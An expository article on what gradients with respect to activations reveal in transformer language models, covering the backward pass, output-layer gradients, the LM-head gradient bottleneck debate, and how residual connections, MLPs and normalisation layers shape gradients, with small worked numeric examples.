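# What gradients with respect to activations reveal about learned representations in transformers

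## Activations, losses and derivatives

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes text as input and, at each point, outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To do this, it computes a series of vectors, called activations, which carry the information the prediction depends on. Researchers usually use "learned representations" to mean these vectors and the patterns in them.

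During training, a loss measures how wrong each prediction is, and backpropagation computes how that loss would change if each activation changed slightly. These derivatives are the activation gradients. Training software normally uses them as an intermediate step in updating the network's weights, then discards them. A researcher who keeps them can see, for every internal vector, which small changes would have made the prediction better or worse.

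### From text to loss

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, the decoder-only (GPT-like) transformer. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of d numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. The residual-stream vector at token t after layer ℓ is written h(ℓ,t), and h(0,t) is the embedding.

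Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads. At position t, a head computes a query vector from that position and a key vector from each position up to and including t. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of further vectors, the values, which it computes from those same positions. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats each position on its own: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. In symbols:

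m(ℓ,t) = h(ℓ−1,t) + Attn(h(ℓ−1,1), …, h(ℓ−1,t))

h(ℓ,t) = m(ℓ,t) + MLP(m(ℓ,t))

These formulas leave out normalisation. Modern models rescale the vector to a standard size before each attention and MLP step, and once more at the end.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, maps the normalised vector to the logits z, one score per token. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the token that actually came next. This loss is about 0.69 if the model gave y a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if the probability was 0.05. A training text has one such loss at every position, and L without an argument will stand for their sum or average, or for a single one of them when only that one is of interest.

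Gaperon, the LLaMA-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A 1,000-token text therefore produces about 131 million residual-stream numbers, counting only the vectors at the ends of layers. All of these numbers change from one text to the next, while the weights stay the same.

The residual stream is a natural place to take derivatives because early layers can affect the prediction only through its vectors h(ℓ,1), h(ℓ,2) and so on at each later layer ℓ. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a proposition for standard transformers: the vector after layer ℓ equals the initial embedding plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs so far, and every component takes its input from that sum. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at token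 t can alter predictions only from t onwards.

### The activation gradient

Suppose someone runs the model on a text, stops at layer ℓ and token t, adds a small vector v to h(ℓ,t), and lets the rest of the computation proceed with the same weights. The loss will come out slightly different. The activation gradient g = ∂L/∂h(ℓ,t) is the vector that predicts the difference:

L(h + v) ≈ L(h) + gᵀv

The gradient has one partial derivative for each coordinate of h. The approximation is first-order, so its error shrinks faster than v as v goes to zero, but the definition does not bound the error for a change of any given finite size.

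The sign of each coordinate of g shows whether the loss rises or falls as that activation increases slightly, and its size is the rate of change. By a standard result given in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024), among all steps of equal Euclidean length, a step along g raises the loss fastest and a step along −g lowers it fastest. The steepest direction changes if length is measured differently, for instance in a way that allows larger steps in coordinates that normally vary a lot. Steps at right angles to g leave the loss unchanged to first order.

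A made-up example with three coordinates shows how much the gradient can differ from the activation. Suppose the activation is h = (3, 0.5, 0) and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is g = (0, −0.4, 0.3). The gradient has length 0.5, so a step of length 0.1 along −g lowers the loss by about 0.05. The first coordinate has the largest activation, but changing it slightly has no first-order effect on the loss. The third coordinate is zero, yet the loss is sensitive to it. The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in what the network has represented on this text, so a feature can be strongly present even when a small change in it would barely affect the loss.

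Sensitivity also depends on the choice of output. The differentiated quantity, called the scalar target, must be a single number, but it need not be the loss. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) differentiate the logit of one chosen token with respect to each input embedding and use the length of the resulting gradient as that input token's influence. In one example, run on the small open model LLaMA-3.2 1B, the prediction that a person is a "liberal" traced back mainly to the token "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to the tokens of "the South". The two results come from the same forward computation and differ only in the scalar target, so a gradient is a well-defined measurement only when its target is stated.

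A weight gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, pooled over every token in the batch, and the optimiser uses it to update the model's parameters. An activation gradient is specific to one vector on one text, and ordinary training does not use it to update the activation itself. Zhao (2026), in *LLM Backward Pass*, defines the two by their roles in the backward pass, which needs the activation gradient at each layer to compute the weight gradients of the layers before it. When an attention head multiplies queries by keys, both factors are activations, so differentiating that product yields two activation gradients and no weight gradient.

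### Jacobians and two ways to multiply by them

A gradient is defined for a function with one output, but a layer has many outputs, so its derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. For a function f that takes P numbers to M numbers, the Jacobian J has M rows and P columns, and the entry in row j, column i is the rate at which output j changes with input i. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of two functions applied in sequence is the product of their Jacobians, with the later function's Jacobian on the left. Like a gradient, a Jacobian is local, so a different text gives a different matrix unless the step is purely linear.

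The function f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁x₂, x₂ + x₃²) has a Jacobian J with rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 6) at the point (2, 1, 3). There are two useful ways to multiply this matrix by a vector.

The Jacobian-vector product Jv maps a small change v in the input to the resulting change in the output. If v = (1, 0, 0), only the first input changes. In this example Jv = (1, 0), so the first output changes at the same rate as the first input, and the second output does not change.

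The vector-Jacobian product goes the other way. It starts from a gradient at the output and gives the gradient at the input:

g_in = Jᵀ g_out

If the loss has gradient g_out = (0.5, −1) with respect to the two outputs, then g_in = (0.5, 0, −6). The middle entry is zero even though x₂ affects both outputs. Its effect on one output raises the loss exactly as fast as its effect on the other lowers it, and the gradient is the sum of the two.

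Both products can be computed without building the Jacobian matrix J. For example, when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, J is zero off the diagonal, so multiplying a vector by J only requires multiplying it entry by entry with J's diagonal. Automatic differentiation software stores a rule like this for each basic operation instead of building the matrix.

### One backward pass, or thousands

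Consider K layers in sequence, each D numbers wide, with a loss at the end. By the chain rule, the gradient at the bottom is a product of K transposed Jacobians and the loss gradient at the top. Multiplying the matrices together first takes on the order of D³ operations per layer, whereas starting from the loss gradient and applying one vector-Jacobian product after another takes on the order of D², because every intermediate result is a vector. These vectors are the activation gradients at each layer, so computing the gradient at the bottom also produces all the others.

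The procedure that Blondel and Roulet set out for such networks runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward and store every activation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the final output.
3. Going from the last layer to the first, take the gradient at the layer's output and compute from it both the gradient at the layer's input and the gradient for the layer's weights.

In a transformer, one vector usually feeds several later computations, and the backward pass adds up the gradients from each of them. A single backward pass from one scalar computes gradients at every layer and token. For the 1,000-token text in the 32-layer model, that means 131 million derivatives.

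The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as running the network. For polynomials, the Baur–Strassen theorem shows that computing the whole gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function. The backward pass also needs the activations to be stored in memory. Jacobian-vector products avoid this storage, but each one measures the effect of a change in only one direction, so finding the gradient of the loss at one 4,096-number vector would take 4,096 passes.

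The advantage disappears when the output is itself a vector. In the 4,096-wide model, the full Jacobian from h(ℓ,t) to the final residual-stream vector at some position has almost 17 million entries. A backward pass that starts from a vector with a one in place j and zeros elsewhere returns only row j, so computing the full matrix takes 4,096 backward passes. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that as the number of outputs grows, working forwards comes to take about as much computation as working backwards, so switching direction would not help much.

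Liu and colleagues avoid computing the full Jacobian matrix by choosing one direction v in the output space in advance and differentiating the single number vᵀy, where y is the final vector. One backward pass then covers all input positions. Other methods need the full matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) averages such Jacobians over a thousand prompts to estimate which words an internal vector disposes a model to produce. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a set of files that applies this method to a model whose internal vectors have 6,144 dimensions. Its makers processed 64 output dimensions at a time, so each prompt required 96 backward passes. Each prompt took almost nine minutes on a machine with eight H200 graphics processors, and 250 prompts took two such machines more than 18 hours.

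### Notation across papers

All vectors here are columns, a Jacobian has one row per output, and the backward step is g_in = Jᵀ g_out. For a linear layer y = Wx, the Jacobian is W, so the backward step is g_in = Wᵀ g_out. Several of the relevant papers use row vectors instead. Ferrando and colleagues do, as does *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), which writes a layer as z = xW and the backward step as δWᵀ. In row notation, W is the transpose of the W above, and the results are the same once this is accounted for. The unembedding matrix is also transposed, so it has one column per vocabulary token.

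Terminology varies between papers more than the mathematics does. Katz and colleagues call the activation gradient δ = ∂L/∂z a "VJP", a term most authors use for the operation that produces it. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) uses "adjoints" for the vectors that enter the backward step, and older work on neural networks uses "error signals".

### Origins

Activation gradients entered neural network research as a way to learn representations. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes how to train hidden units, "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The method computes the derivative of the error with respect to each hidden unit's output, working down from the top layer, and uses it to calculate the weight changes. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently found variants of this method. In one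 experiment, Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a small network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each person, so it contained no information about how people were related. After training, one hidden unit mostly separated English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

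Researchers later used the same derivatives to inspect trained networks. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiated an image classifier's score for one class with respect to the pixels and displayed the absolute values as an image, called a saliency map. They credited a similar earlier technique to Baehrens and colleagues. They used the maps to locate objects in a public competition, with a network trained only on image labels and not on object positions. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train on positions. The gradient therefore carried information about where the object was, though a map might cover only the object's most distinctive part. For language models, researchers replaced pixels with token embeddings and summarised each token's gradient by its length. An embedding is h(0,t), the bottom of the residual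 stream, and the same backward pass has already computed the gradient at every layer above it.

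## The gradient at the output

The first two steps of the backward pass have short exact formulas. The first step gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The second gives the gradient with respect to the last hidden state, the vector that the unembedding matrix W_U turns into logits. A prediction's loss affects the gradients in lower layers only through this second gradient.

### Prediction minus target

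In terms of the logits, the loss for a target token y is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A small rise in the logit of token k changes the second term at the rate exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. The first term changes only if k is the target, and then at the rate −1. The derivative is therefore p_k for every other token and p_y − 1 for the target. The usual shorthand is

∂L/∂z = p − y

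where y now stands for a vector with a one in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. If a model gives the target a probability of 0.7 and two other tokens 0.2 and 0.1, the logit gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Its entries always sum to zero, because the probabilities sum to one.

The logits are z = W_U h, so the backward step for a linear layer gives the gradient at the last hidden state:

g = W_Uᵀ(p − y) = (p_y − 1) w_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k w_k

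Here w_k is the row of W_U for token k. The formula leaves out the final norm, which rescales the gradient and removes part of it during the backward pass. Katz and colleagues derive the same weighted sum, also without the norm, and describe it as dominated by the target's vector. The target's weight is as large as all the other weights combined, with the opposite sign. The gradient is therefore the average token vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the target's vector. A step against the gradient moves the hidden state towards the target's vector and away from that average.

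A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to check this by hand. Let the rows of W_U be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0), let the hidden state be h = (0, 1), and let a be the target. The logits are 0, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, and the loss is 1.551. The gradient is

g ≈ 0.212·a + 0.576·b + 0.212·c − a ≈ (−1.000, 0.576)

Subtracting 0.1·g from the hidden state gives (0.1, 0.942). The probability of a rises to 0.242 and the loss falls by 0.131, while the first-order formula predicts 0.133. With a step ten times as long, the loss falls by 1.02, against a predicted 1.33. The formula overestimates the decrease both times because the loss is a convex function of the last hidden state. As the step proceeds, the model's expectation moves towards the target and the slope flattens.

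### A small gradient can sit on a decisive activation

The length of p − y lies between 1 − p_y and about 1.41 times that, so the gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. In the example, the hidden state (5, 0) gives the target a probability of 0.993. The gradient there is about (−0.007, 0.007), about 120 times shorter than before. Yet the prediction depends entirely on the activation, since replacing it with zeros would make the three tokens equally likely and raise the loss from 0.007 to 1.10. A small loss gradient therefore doesn't show that an activation is unused, which is also a problem for methods that use gradients to estimate importance.

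At the other extreme, the gradient levels off. When the target's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the loss doubles, but the weight on the target's vector only changes from −0.999 to −0.999999.

A large gradient does not always mean the model got something wrong. Suppose two tokens follow a context equally often, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. No better prediction is possible, but each text still produces a gradient equal to half the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The gradient's direction reverses depending on which token comes next, so it averages to zero across texts.

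### Choosing what to differentiate

The three-token model also shows how much the choice of scalar target matters. The table compares five targets for token a at three hidden states, one each where the model is unsure, confidently right and confidently wrong. The symbol w̄ denotes the average row Σ_k p_k w_k.

| Scalar target | Gradient at h | h = (0, 1), p_a = 0.212 | h = (5, 0), p_a = 0.993 | h = (−5, 0), p_a = 0.00005 |
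|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of a | w_a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Logit of a minus logit of b | w_a − w_b | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Log-probability of a | w_a − w̄ | (1.000, −0.576) | (0.007, −0.007) | (1.993, −0.007) |
| Probability of a | p_a (w_a − w̄) | (0.212, −0.122) | (0.007, −0.007) | (0.00009, about 0) |
| Log-odds of a | (w_a − w̄) / (1 − p_a) | (1.269, −0.731) | (1.007, −0.993) | (1.993, −0.007) |

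The loss is minus the log-probability, so its gradient is the third row with the signs reversed. The last three targets depend only on p_a, so by the chain rule their gradients on a given text lie along the same line, at this layer and every layer below, and differ only in length and sign. The differences in length matter when a researcher averages over texts. Averaging gradients of the probability gives almost no weight to texts where the model assigned the token a very low probability, while averaging gradients of the log-probability gives almost none to texts where the assigned probability was already close to 1.

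Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), stay sensitive to changes in probability near both 0 and 1. When a token's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, the chance of any other token shrinks by a factor of ten thousand. The log-probability rises by only 0.01, while the log-odds rise by 9.2. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the Llama 2 model, uses log-odds to measure interventions for this reason.

A logit difference can be used to study what favours one token over another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, and here the researcher measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, such as evidence that the answer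 is a city. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies the same idea to gradients. It subtracts the output for a chosen alternative token before differentiating, then sums the absolute entries of the gradient at each input token to score that token's influence.

The choice of output can change where an effect appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on prompts that call for a fact about a subject. The last token of the subject stood out strongly when the effect was measured by probability, with a ratio of 4.33, but the ratio was 1.22 when the same kind of patch was measured by logit difference. Those experiments replaced activations and did not use gradients, but computing a gradient requires the same choice of output.

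### Shifting every logit at once

Another weakness of single logits is that their gradients can change while the model's predictions stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number may depend on the input. If a classifier has logits f_k(x), then a second one with logits f_k(x) + s(x), for any differentiable function s, makes identical predictions and has identical losses and loss gradients. But the gradient of each logit differs by the gradient of s, which can be anything.

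In the three-token model, adding the vector (0, 5) to every row of W_U produces such a shift. The gradient of a's logit changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5), so the second coordinate, which had no effect on that logit before, now seems to matter most. The gradient of the loss is still (−1.000, 0.576) because the entries of p − y sum to zero, so the added vector cancels, as it also does in the gradient of a logit difference.

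Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why single-logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers look so meaningful if they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained classifiers to bring that implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, the gradients became more structured and explained the classifier's outputs better. Training them to move it further away had the opposite effect. So a single-logit gradient may well contain real information, but it need not be about how the model chooses between answers. The same caution applies to language-model studies that differentiate one token's logit, including the "Columbia" example from *Jacobian Scopes*.

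The common shift also matters in language-model training. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) tracks the size of the raw logits separately from their size after removing the shared component, because ordinary cross-entropy does not constrain that component. One remedy it describes is the z-loss, a penalty proportional to (log Z)², where Z = Σ_j exp(z_j). With a coefficient c, the penalty adds 2c·log Z·p to the logit gradient. The gradient's entries then no longer sum to zero, and the total training loss changes under a common shift. To get the gradient of the prediction error alone for a model trained this way, a researcher has to differentiate the cross-entropy without the penalty.

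### How much of p − y reaches the hidden state

In the three-token example the logit gradient is (−0.788, 0.576, 0.212), which has three numbers, while the hidden state has two. Because c's row is the negative of a's, the logits of a and c always sum to zero, and no hidden state can raise both. The logit gradient splits into two perpendicular parts:

(−0.788, 0.576, 0.212) = (−0.5, 0.576, 0.5) + (−0.288, 0, −0.288)

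A change in h can produce the logit changes in the first part but not those in the second, which W_Uᵀ maps to zero.

The mismatch is usually far larger in real models, whose vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, many times the number of hidden dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Gradient Bottleneck*, measured the part of the logit gradient that W_Uᵀ sends to zero in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. That part had 95–99% of the gradient's norm, or length. The surviving part had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the full gradient.

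A loss of 95% of the gradient's length leaves √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, and a loss of 99% leaves 14%. The two shares sum to more than 100% because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up, not their lengths. In the small example, the lost part has 41% of the length and the surviving part has 91%. Measured in squared length, 2–10% of the gradient survives a loss of 95–99%. The cosine between a vector and its perpendicular projection equals the surviving share of its length, so the reported cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 are the same finding in another form.

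Losses this large would be expected even without a special defect in the trained matrix. A random subspace of D dimensions inside V dimensions captures, on average, a share D/V of a vector's squared length. For a hidden width of 576 and a vocabulary of 49,152, the expected loss is 99.4% of the norm. Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of over 99% for a model of this width with 135 million parameters. Godey and Artzi compare the trained head to a random projection and note that the head has not learned to preserve the largest directions of the gradient.

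The gradient g is still the exact derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden state h. The part of p − y lost in the compression corresponds only to logit changes that no small change in h could produce while W_U stays fixed. But two errors that differ only in that part give the same g, so g does not in general determine which tokens the model over- or underrated.

### Does the compression slow training?

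Godey and Artzi go beyond the geometric claim and argue that the output matrix, which they call the LM head, discards useful training signal and so slows learning. In their main experiment, they trained eight models with the same six-layer transformer, 4,096 numbers wide, and about two billion parameters each. They built each head as a product of two matrices to limit its rank, the number of independent directions it can carry, to between 32 and 4,096. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the models with lower-rank heads had higher losses and worse benchmark scores. The rank-32 model converged up to 16 times more slowly than the rank-4,096 model.

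Godey and Artzi attribute the gap to the gradient alone, but a low-rank head also restricts the predictions the model can make. Basri and Jacobs (2026) give some support for setting this restriction aside. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, they prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. However, their result shows only that suitable hidden states exist, not that training finds them equally easily at every rank, and the loss also depends on unlikely tokens.

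*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated the two effects. In one condition, the model computed its logits with the full head, and the head received its normal weight update. Only the gradient sent to the hidden state passed through a lower-rank approximation of the head, and Murugan rescaled that gradient to its usual size so only its direction differed. In the other condition, the head itself had low rank, as in the original experiment. The table shows how much each change raised the validation loss, averaged over five runs.

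| Model | Rank kept | Low rank in the backward pass only | Low-rank head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | +0.0634 | +0.1443 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 8 | +0.0804 | +0.1834 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | +0.2016 | +0.2928 |
| 8,192-token vocabulary, width 96 | 48 | +0.0586 | +0.1795 |

In the larger model, removing gradient directions accounts for only about a third of the harm from a low-rank head. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the backward-only effect runs from 0.0167 to 0.1005 and includes zero without the run that Murugan also used to choose learning rates. The gap between the two conditions is more certain. In the byte-level model, however, removing gradient directions accounts for 44% of the harm at rank 16 and 69% at rank 4. The share could be larger in Godey and Artzi's most extreme model, because it kept only one direction in 128, compared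 with one in eight here.

Murugan also objects to the word "lost". The gradient for the head's own weights is (p − y)hᵀ, which contains the whole logit gradient, including the part that never reaches h. In the three-token example, one update along this gradient changes the rows of a and c by different amounts, so they are no longer exact opposites. The hidden state can then raise both logits together, which was impossible before. When Murugan removed the part that never reaches h from the head's update in the byte-level model, the loss rose by 0.6252, more than in any condition in the table. This shows that the head needs that part of the error, but not whether the rest of the network would also benefit from it.

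The second piece of evidence for a harmful bottleneck is SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly drawn symbol. A model only has to predict that symbol again, yet ordinary transformers fail when the vocabulary is large. Murugan attributes this to a shortage of examples. At a vocabulary of 131,072, the original runs covered 41 million positions, or roughly 300 per symbol. But each sequence was 64 positions long, so a symbol appeared in only about 4.9 independently drawn sequences. To test this explanation, Murugan trained a simple linear model to map each symbol to another fixed symbol, always with 128 training positions per symbol. It reached 100% accuracy when those positions came from 128 separate draws, but 26.6% when they came from two draws repeated 64 times each. Too few draws can therefore cause this kind of failure without any change in the head.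 This does not prove that they caused the original failures, because a transformer can use context in ways a linear model can't.

In a further control, Murugan added up to 3,840 output classes that were never correct to a model with 256 real ones, and the loss barely changed. This control is weaker than it looks because a model soon learns to give such classes almost no probability, which makes their entries in p − y almost vanish. The error therefore stayed mostly within the original 256 classes even as the nominal vocabulary grew sixteenfold.

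Godey and Artzi's newer work adds a second output route. Their copy-paste model can predict the next token either through the normal head or by pointing at an earlier position and copying its token. The pointing scores have one entry per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary token, so their gradient loses much less on the way to the hidden states. On SpamLang with 512,000 symbols, an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy and the copy-paste model solved the task. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because pointing at any earlier position gives the right answer for every symbol, so the new route also removes the need to see each symbol many times.

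Two experiments on ordinary text are more informative. At 135 million parameters, the copy-paste model's validation loss was 0.031 lower than the ordinary model's. This advantage fell to 0.008 when Godey and Artzi kept the copying route but blocked its gradient from reaching the transformer. They then trained models on bytes. These models have 257 possible outputs, fewer than their 576 hidden dimensions, so no part of the logit gradient has to be lost. The copying route brought no gain there, although the model used it about as much. Copy-paste models with 1.7 billion parameters also predicted tokens better where they hardly copied, which suggests that the underlying transformer had learned more.

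Both results fit the bottleneck account, but both have other possible explanations. Blocking the gradient also prevents the transformer from forming the features that pointing requires, which might hurt any new output module. Switching from tokens to bytes changes what there is to copy as well as the shape of the head. Each comparison uses a single run per condition. Murugan asked for a demonstration that keeps the model's predictions fixed, supplies the missing signal by another route and beats ordinary training. Copy-paste models beat ordinary training, but they change how the model predicts. Murugan tried separate feedback routes in much smaller models and found no reliable gain over well-tuned backpropagation.

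The geometric finding still holds, as does the finding that two-billion-parameter models train more slowly with low-rank heads. But the slowdown cannot be attributed to the gradient alone, because Murugan's control shows that the forward restriction can cause much of the damage. How much it causes at scale is unknown, since the larger of Murugan's models has 2.26 million parameters, nearly a thousand times fewer than Godey and Artzi's, and trained on 1.23 million tokens instead of 11 billion. It also remains unclear whether an ordinary full-width head hinders a large model, though the blocked-gradient experiment is the best evidence so far that it does. Reducing the rank only in the backward pass of one of the two-billion-parameter models would directly test whether the gradient causes the slowdown.

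## Passing the gradient down through norms, MLPs and residual connections

From the last hidden state, the gradient passes down through residual connections, MLPs, norms and attention. Each component multiplies the gradient by its transposed Jacobian, g_in = Jᵀ g_out. Only attention mixes tokens, so for the other components we can follow a single token's gradient vector.

### Residual connections

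Call one attention or MLP step, together with its norm, a block. A 32-layer model has 64 of them. If f is the function a block computes, the forward step is

h_out = h_in + f(h_in)

The Jacobian of this step is I + J_block, where I is the identity matrix and J_block is the Jacobian of f. The backward step is therefore

g_in = g_out + J_blockᵀ g_out

A residual block passes the gradient at its output to its input unchanged and adds a correction for the input's effect on f. Since every block does this, the gradient at the top reaches each layer directly, along with the corrections from the blocks above that layer.

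The correction can be large enough to cancel the gradient. Suppose a block erases the component of its input along some direction by adding the exact negative of that component. The gradient and the correction then sum to zero along that direction, so no gradient passes further down along it. This is correct because the block erases anything the lower layers write there.

### MLP neurons

Each neuron in an MLP has a vector of input weights u and a vector of output weights v. It computes the number a = uᵀx from its input x, applies a nonlinear function φ, and adds φ(a)·v to the output. Going backwards, vᵀg is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. Multiplying this by the slope φ′(a) gives the gradient at a, and the neuron then adds that number times u to the gradient at x:

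g_x = g + Σ φ′(a)·(vᵀg)·u

The sum runs over all neurons, and the g in front of it comes from the residual connection.

We can extend the three-token example one block down. Its hidden state was h = (0, 1), with gradient (−1.000, 0.576). Suppose a block with one neuron and no norm produced h from x = (0, 0.5). The neuron has input weights (1, 2) and output weights (0, 0.5), and φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Then a = 1, so the neuron adds (0, 0.5) to x, which gives h = (0, 1).

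On the way back, the neuron's gradient is 0.5 × 0.576 = 0.288. The slope of the ReLU is 1 here, so the gradient at x is

(−1.000, 0.576) + 0.288·(1, 2) = (−0.712, 1.152)

Raising the first coordinate of x still favours the target token a, but less than before, because it also activates a neuron that raises the logit of the wrong token b. The second coordinate now matters twice as much, because raising it increases b's logit both directly and through the neuron. Subtracting a tenth of this gradient from x lowers the loss by 0.178, compared with a first-order prediction of 0.183.

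If the neuron instead has a bias of −2, then a = −1 and the neuron is off. It adds nothing, so h equals x and the gradient at both is (−1.000, 0.452). The derivative with respect to the neuron's output is still 0.226, so the loss would rise if the neuron fired. But the ReLU's slope is zero, so none of that derivative reaches x. The gradient at x therefore does not show that a larger change in x could switch the neuron on.

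Many current models use gated MLPs instead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, write out a common version called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two vectors of input weights, u and w, and computes SiLU(a)·b, where a = uᵀx, b = wᵀx and SiLU(a) = a/(1 + exp(−a)). By the product rule, its contribution to the gradient at x is

(vᵀg)·(b·SiLU′(a)·u + SiLU(a)·w)

A neuron in a gated MLP can pass gradient back even when its output is zero. At a = 0, for instance, SiLU is zero but its slope is 0.5, so the neuron still adds 0.5·(vᵀg)·b·u to the gradient below it.

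### Additive but not linear

The residual stream is a sum, but that does not make the whole network roughly linear, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains. If a researcher adds a vector v at an early layer, the later vector changes by v plus the changes in the outputs of the blocks in between, which now receive different inputs.

In the example, with the neuron's original weights and no bias, adding v = (0, −1) to x changes h by (0, −1.5). The residual connection alone would change h by (0, −1). The Jacobian I + J_block predicts a change of (0, −2) because it holds the neuron's response rate constant, but the neuron switches off partway.

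The note also points out that any layered network is trivially a sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on all earlier ones. It acknowledges that adding vectors to the residual stream often works well in practice, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easier to learn. However, the architecture does not guarantee linearity, so methods that depend on it must be justified by their results.

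### Norms

Llama-like models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector h of d numbers by its root mean square, r = √(‖h‖²/d). Changing one coordinate h_j has two effects on the output y = h/r. It changes y_j directly at the rate 1/r, and it changes r at the rate h_j/(d·r), which rescales every coordinate. The second effect contributes −h_i h_j/(d·r³) to the derivative of y_i. Because d·r² equals ‖h‖², the two effects combine into

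J = (1/r)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

where ĥ is h scaled to length one. As *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) describes it, backpropagation first removes the part of the gradient that lies along the activation, then divides the rest by r. Real models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain, and the backward pass applies the same gains before these two steps. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean as well, so its backward pass also removes any part of the gradient that would shift all coordinates equally.

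If we put an RMSNorm in front of the three-token model's output matrix and let the final residual vector be h = (1, 1), with a again as the target, then r = 1 and the norm leaves the vector unchanged. The gradient after the norm is about (−0.595, 0.468). The norm's backward pass removes the part along (1, 1), which leaves (−0.532, 0.532) at h. If the residual vector were (10, 10), the normalised vector, the probabilities and the loss would all be the same, but the gradient at h would be ten times smaller.

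Large activations receive small gradients through a norm, but they are no less important. If two activation vectors differ only in length, changing each by 1% of its length in the same direction has the same effect on the loss. Comparing raw gradient lengths across tokens or layers therefore partly measures how long the activations are.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured this in models they trained and in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The first token of a text often has enormous activations and receives unusually large gradients through attention. In these models, the norm shrank the gradient most where activations were largest. But the length of the residual-stream gradient changed little across most blocks, even at the first token. The division by r applies only to the block's correction, while the rest of the gradient bypasses the norm.

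They then tested whether training enlarges these activations in response to the gradient. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, they weakened the gradients in part of attention by changing its backward rule but not its forward formula. The first token's activations ended up clearly smaller. This is good evidence that gradient pressure contributes to their growth, although it does not rule out other causes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains why such growth is possible. Later blocks receive normalised inputs, so a model can make a residual vector very long without much changing what the next block computes.

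### Gradient times activation at the top

The second consequence of the norm's Jacobian is that, at the final residual vector, the gradient is perpendicular to the activation:

g·h = 0

The final norm discards the length of the final residual vector, so stretching that vector doesn't change the loss. Researchers often estimate how much each coordinate matters by multiplying its gradient by its activation. At the final residual vector, these products always sum to zero, however confident or mistaken the model is, because their sum measures how the loss changes as the vector is stretched. In the example with h = (1, 1), the products are −0.532 and 0.532. Since the total is always zero, it can't be used to tell whether the vector matters.

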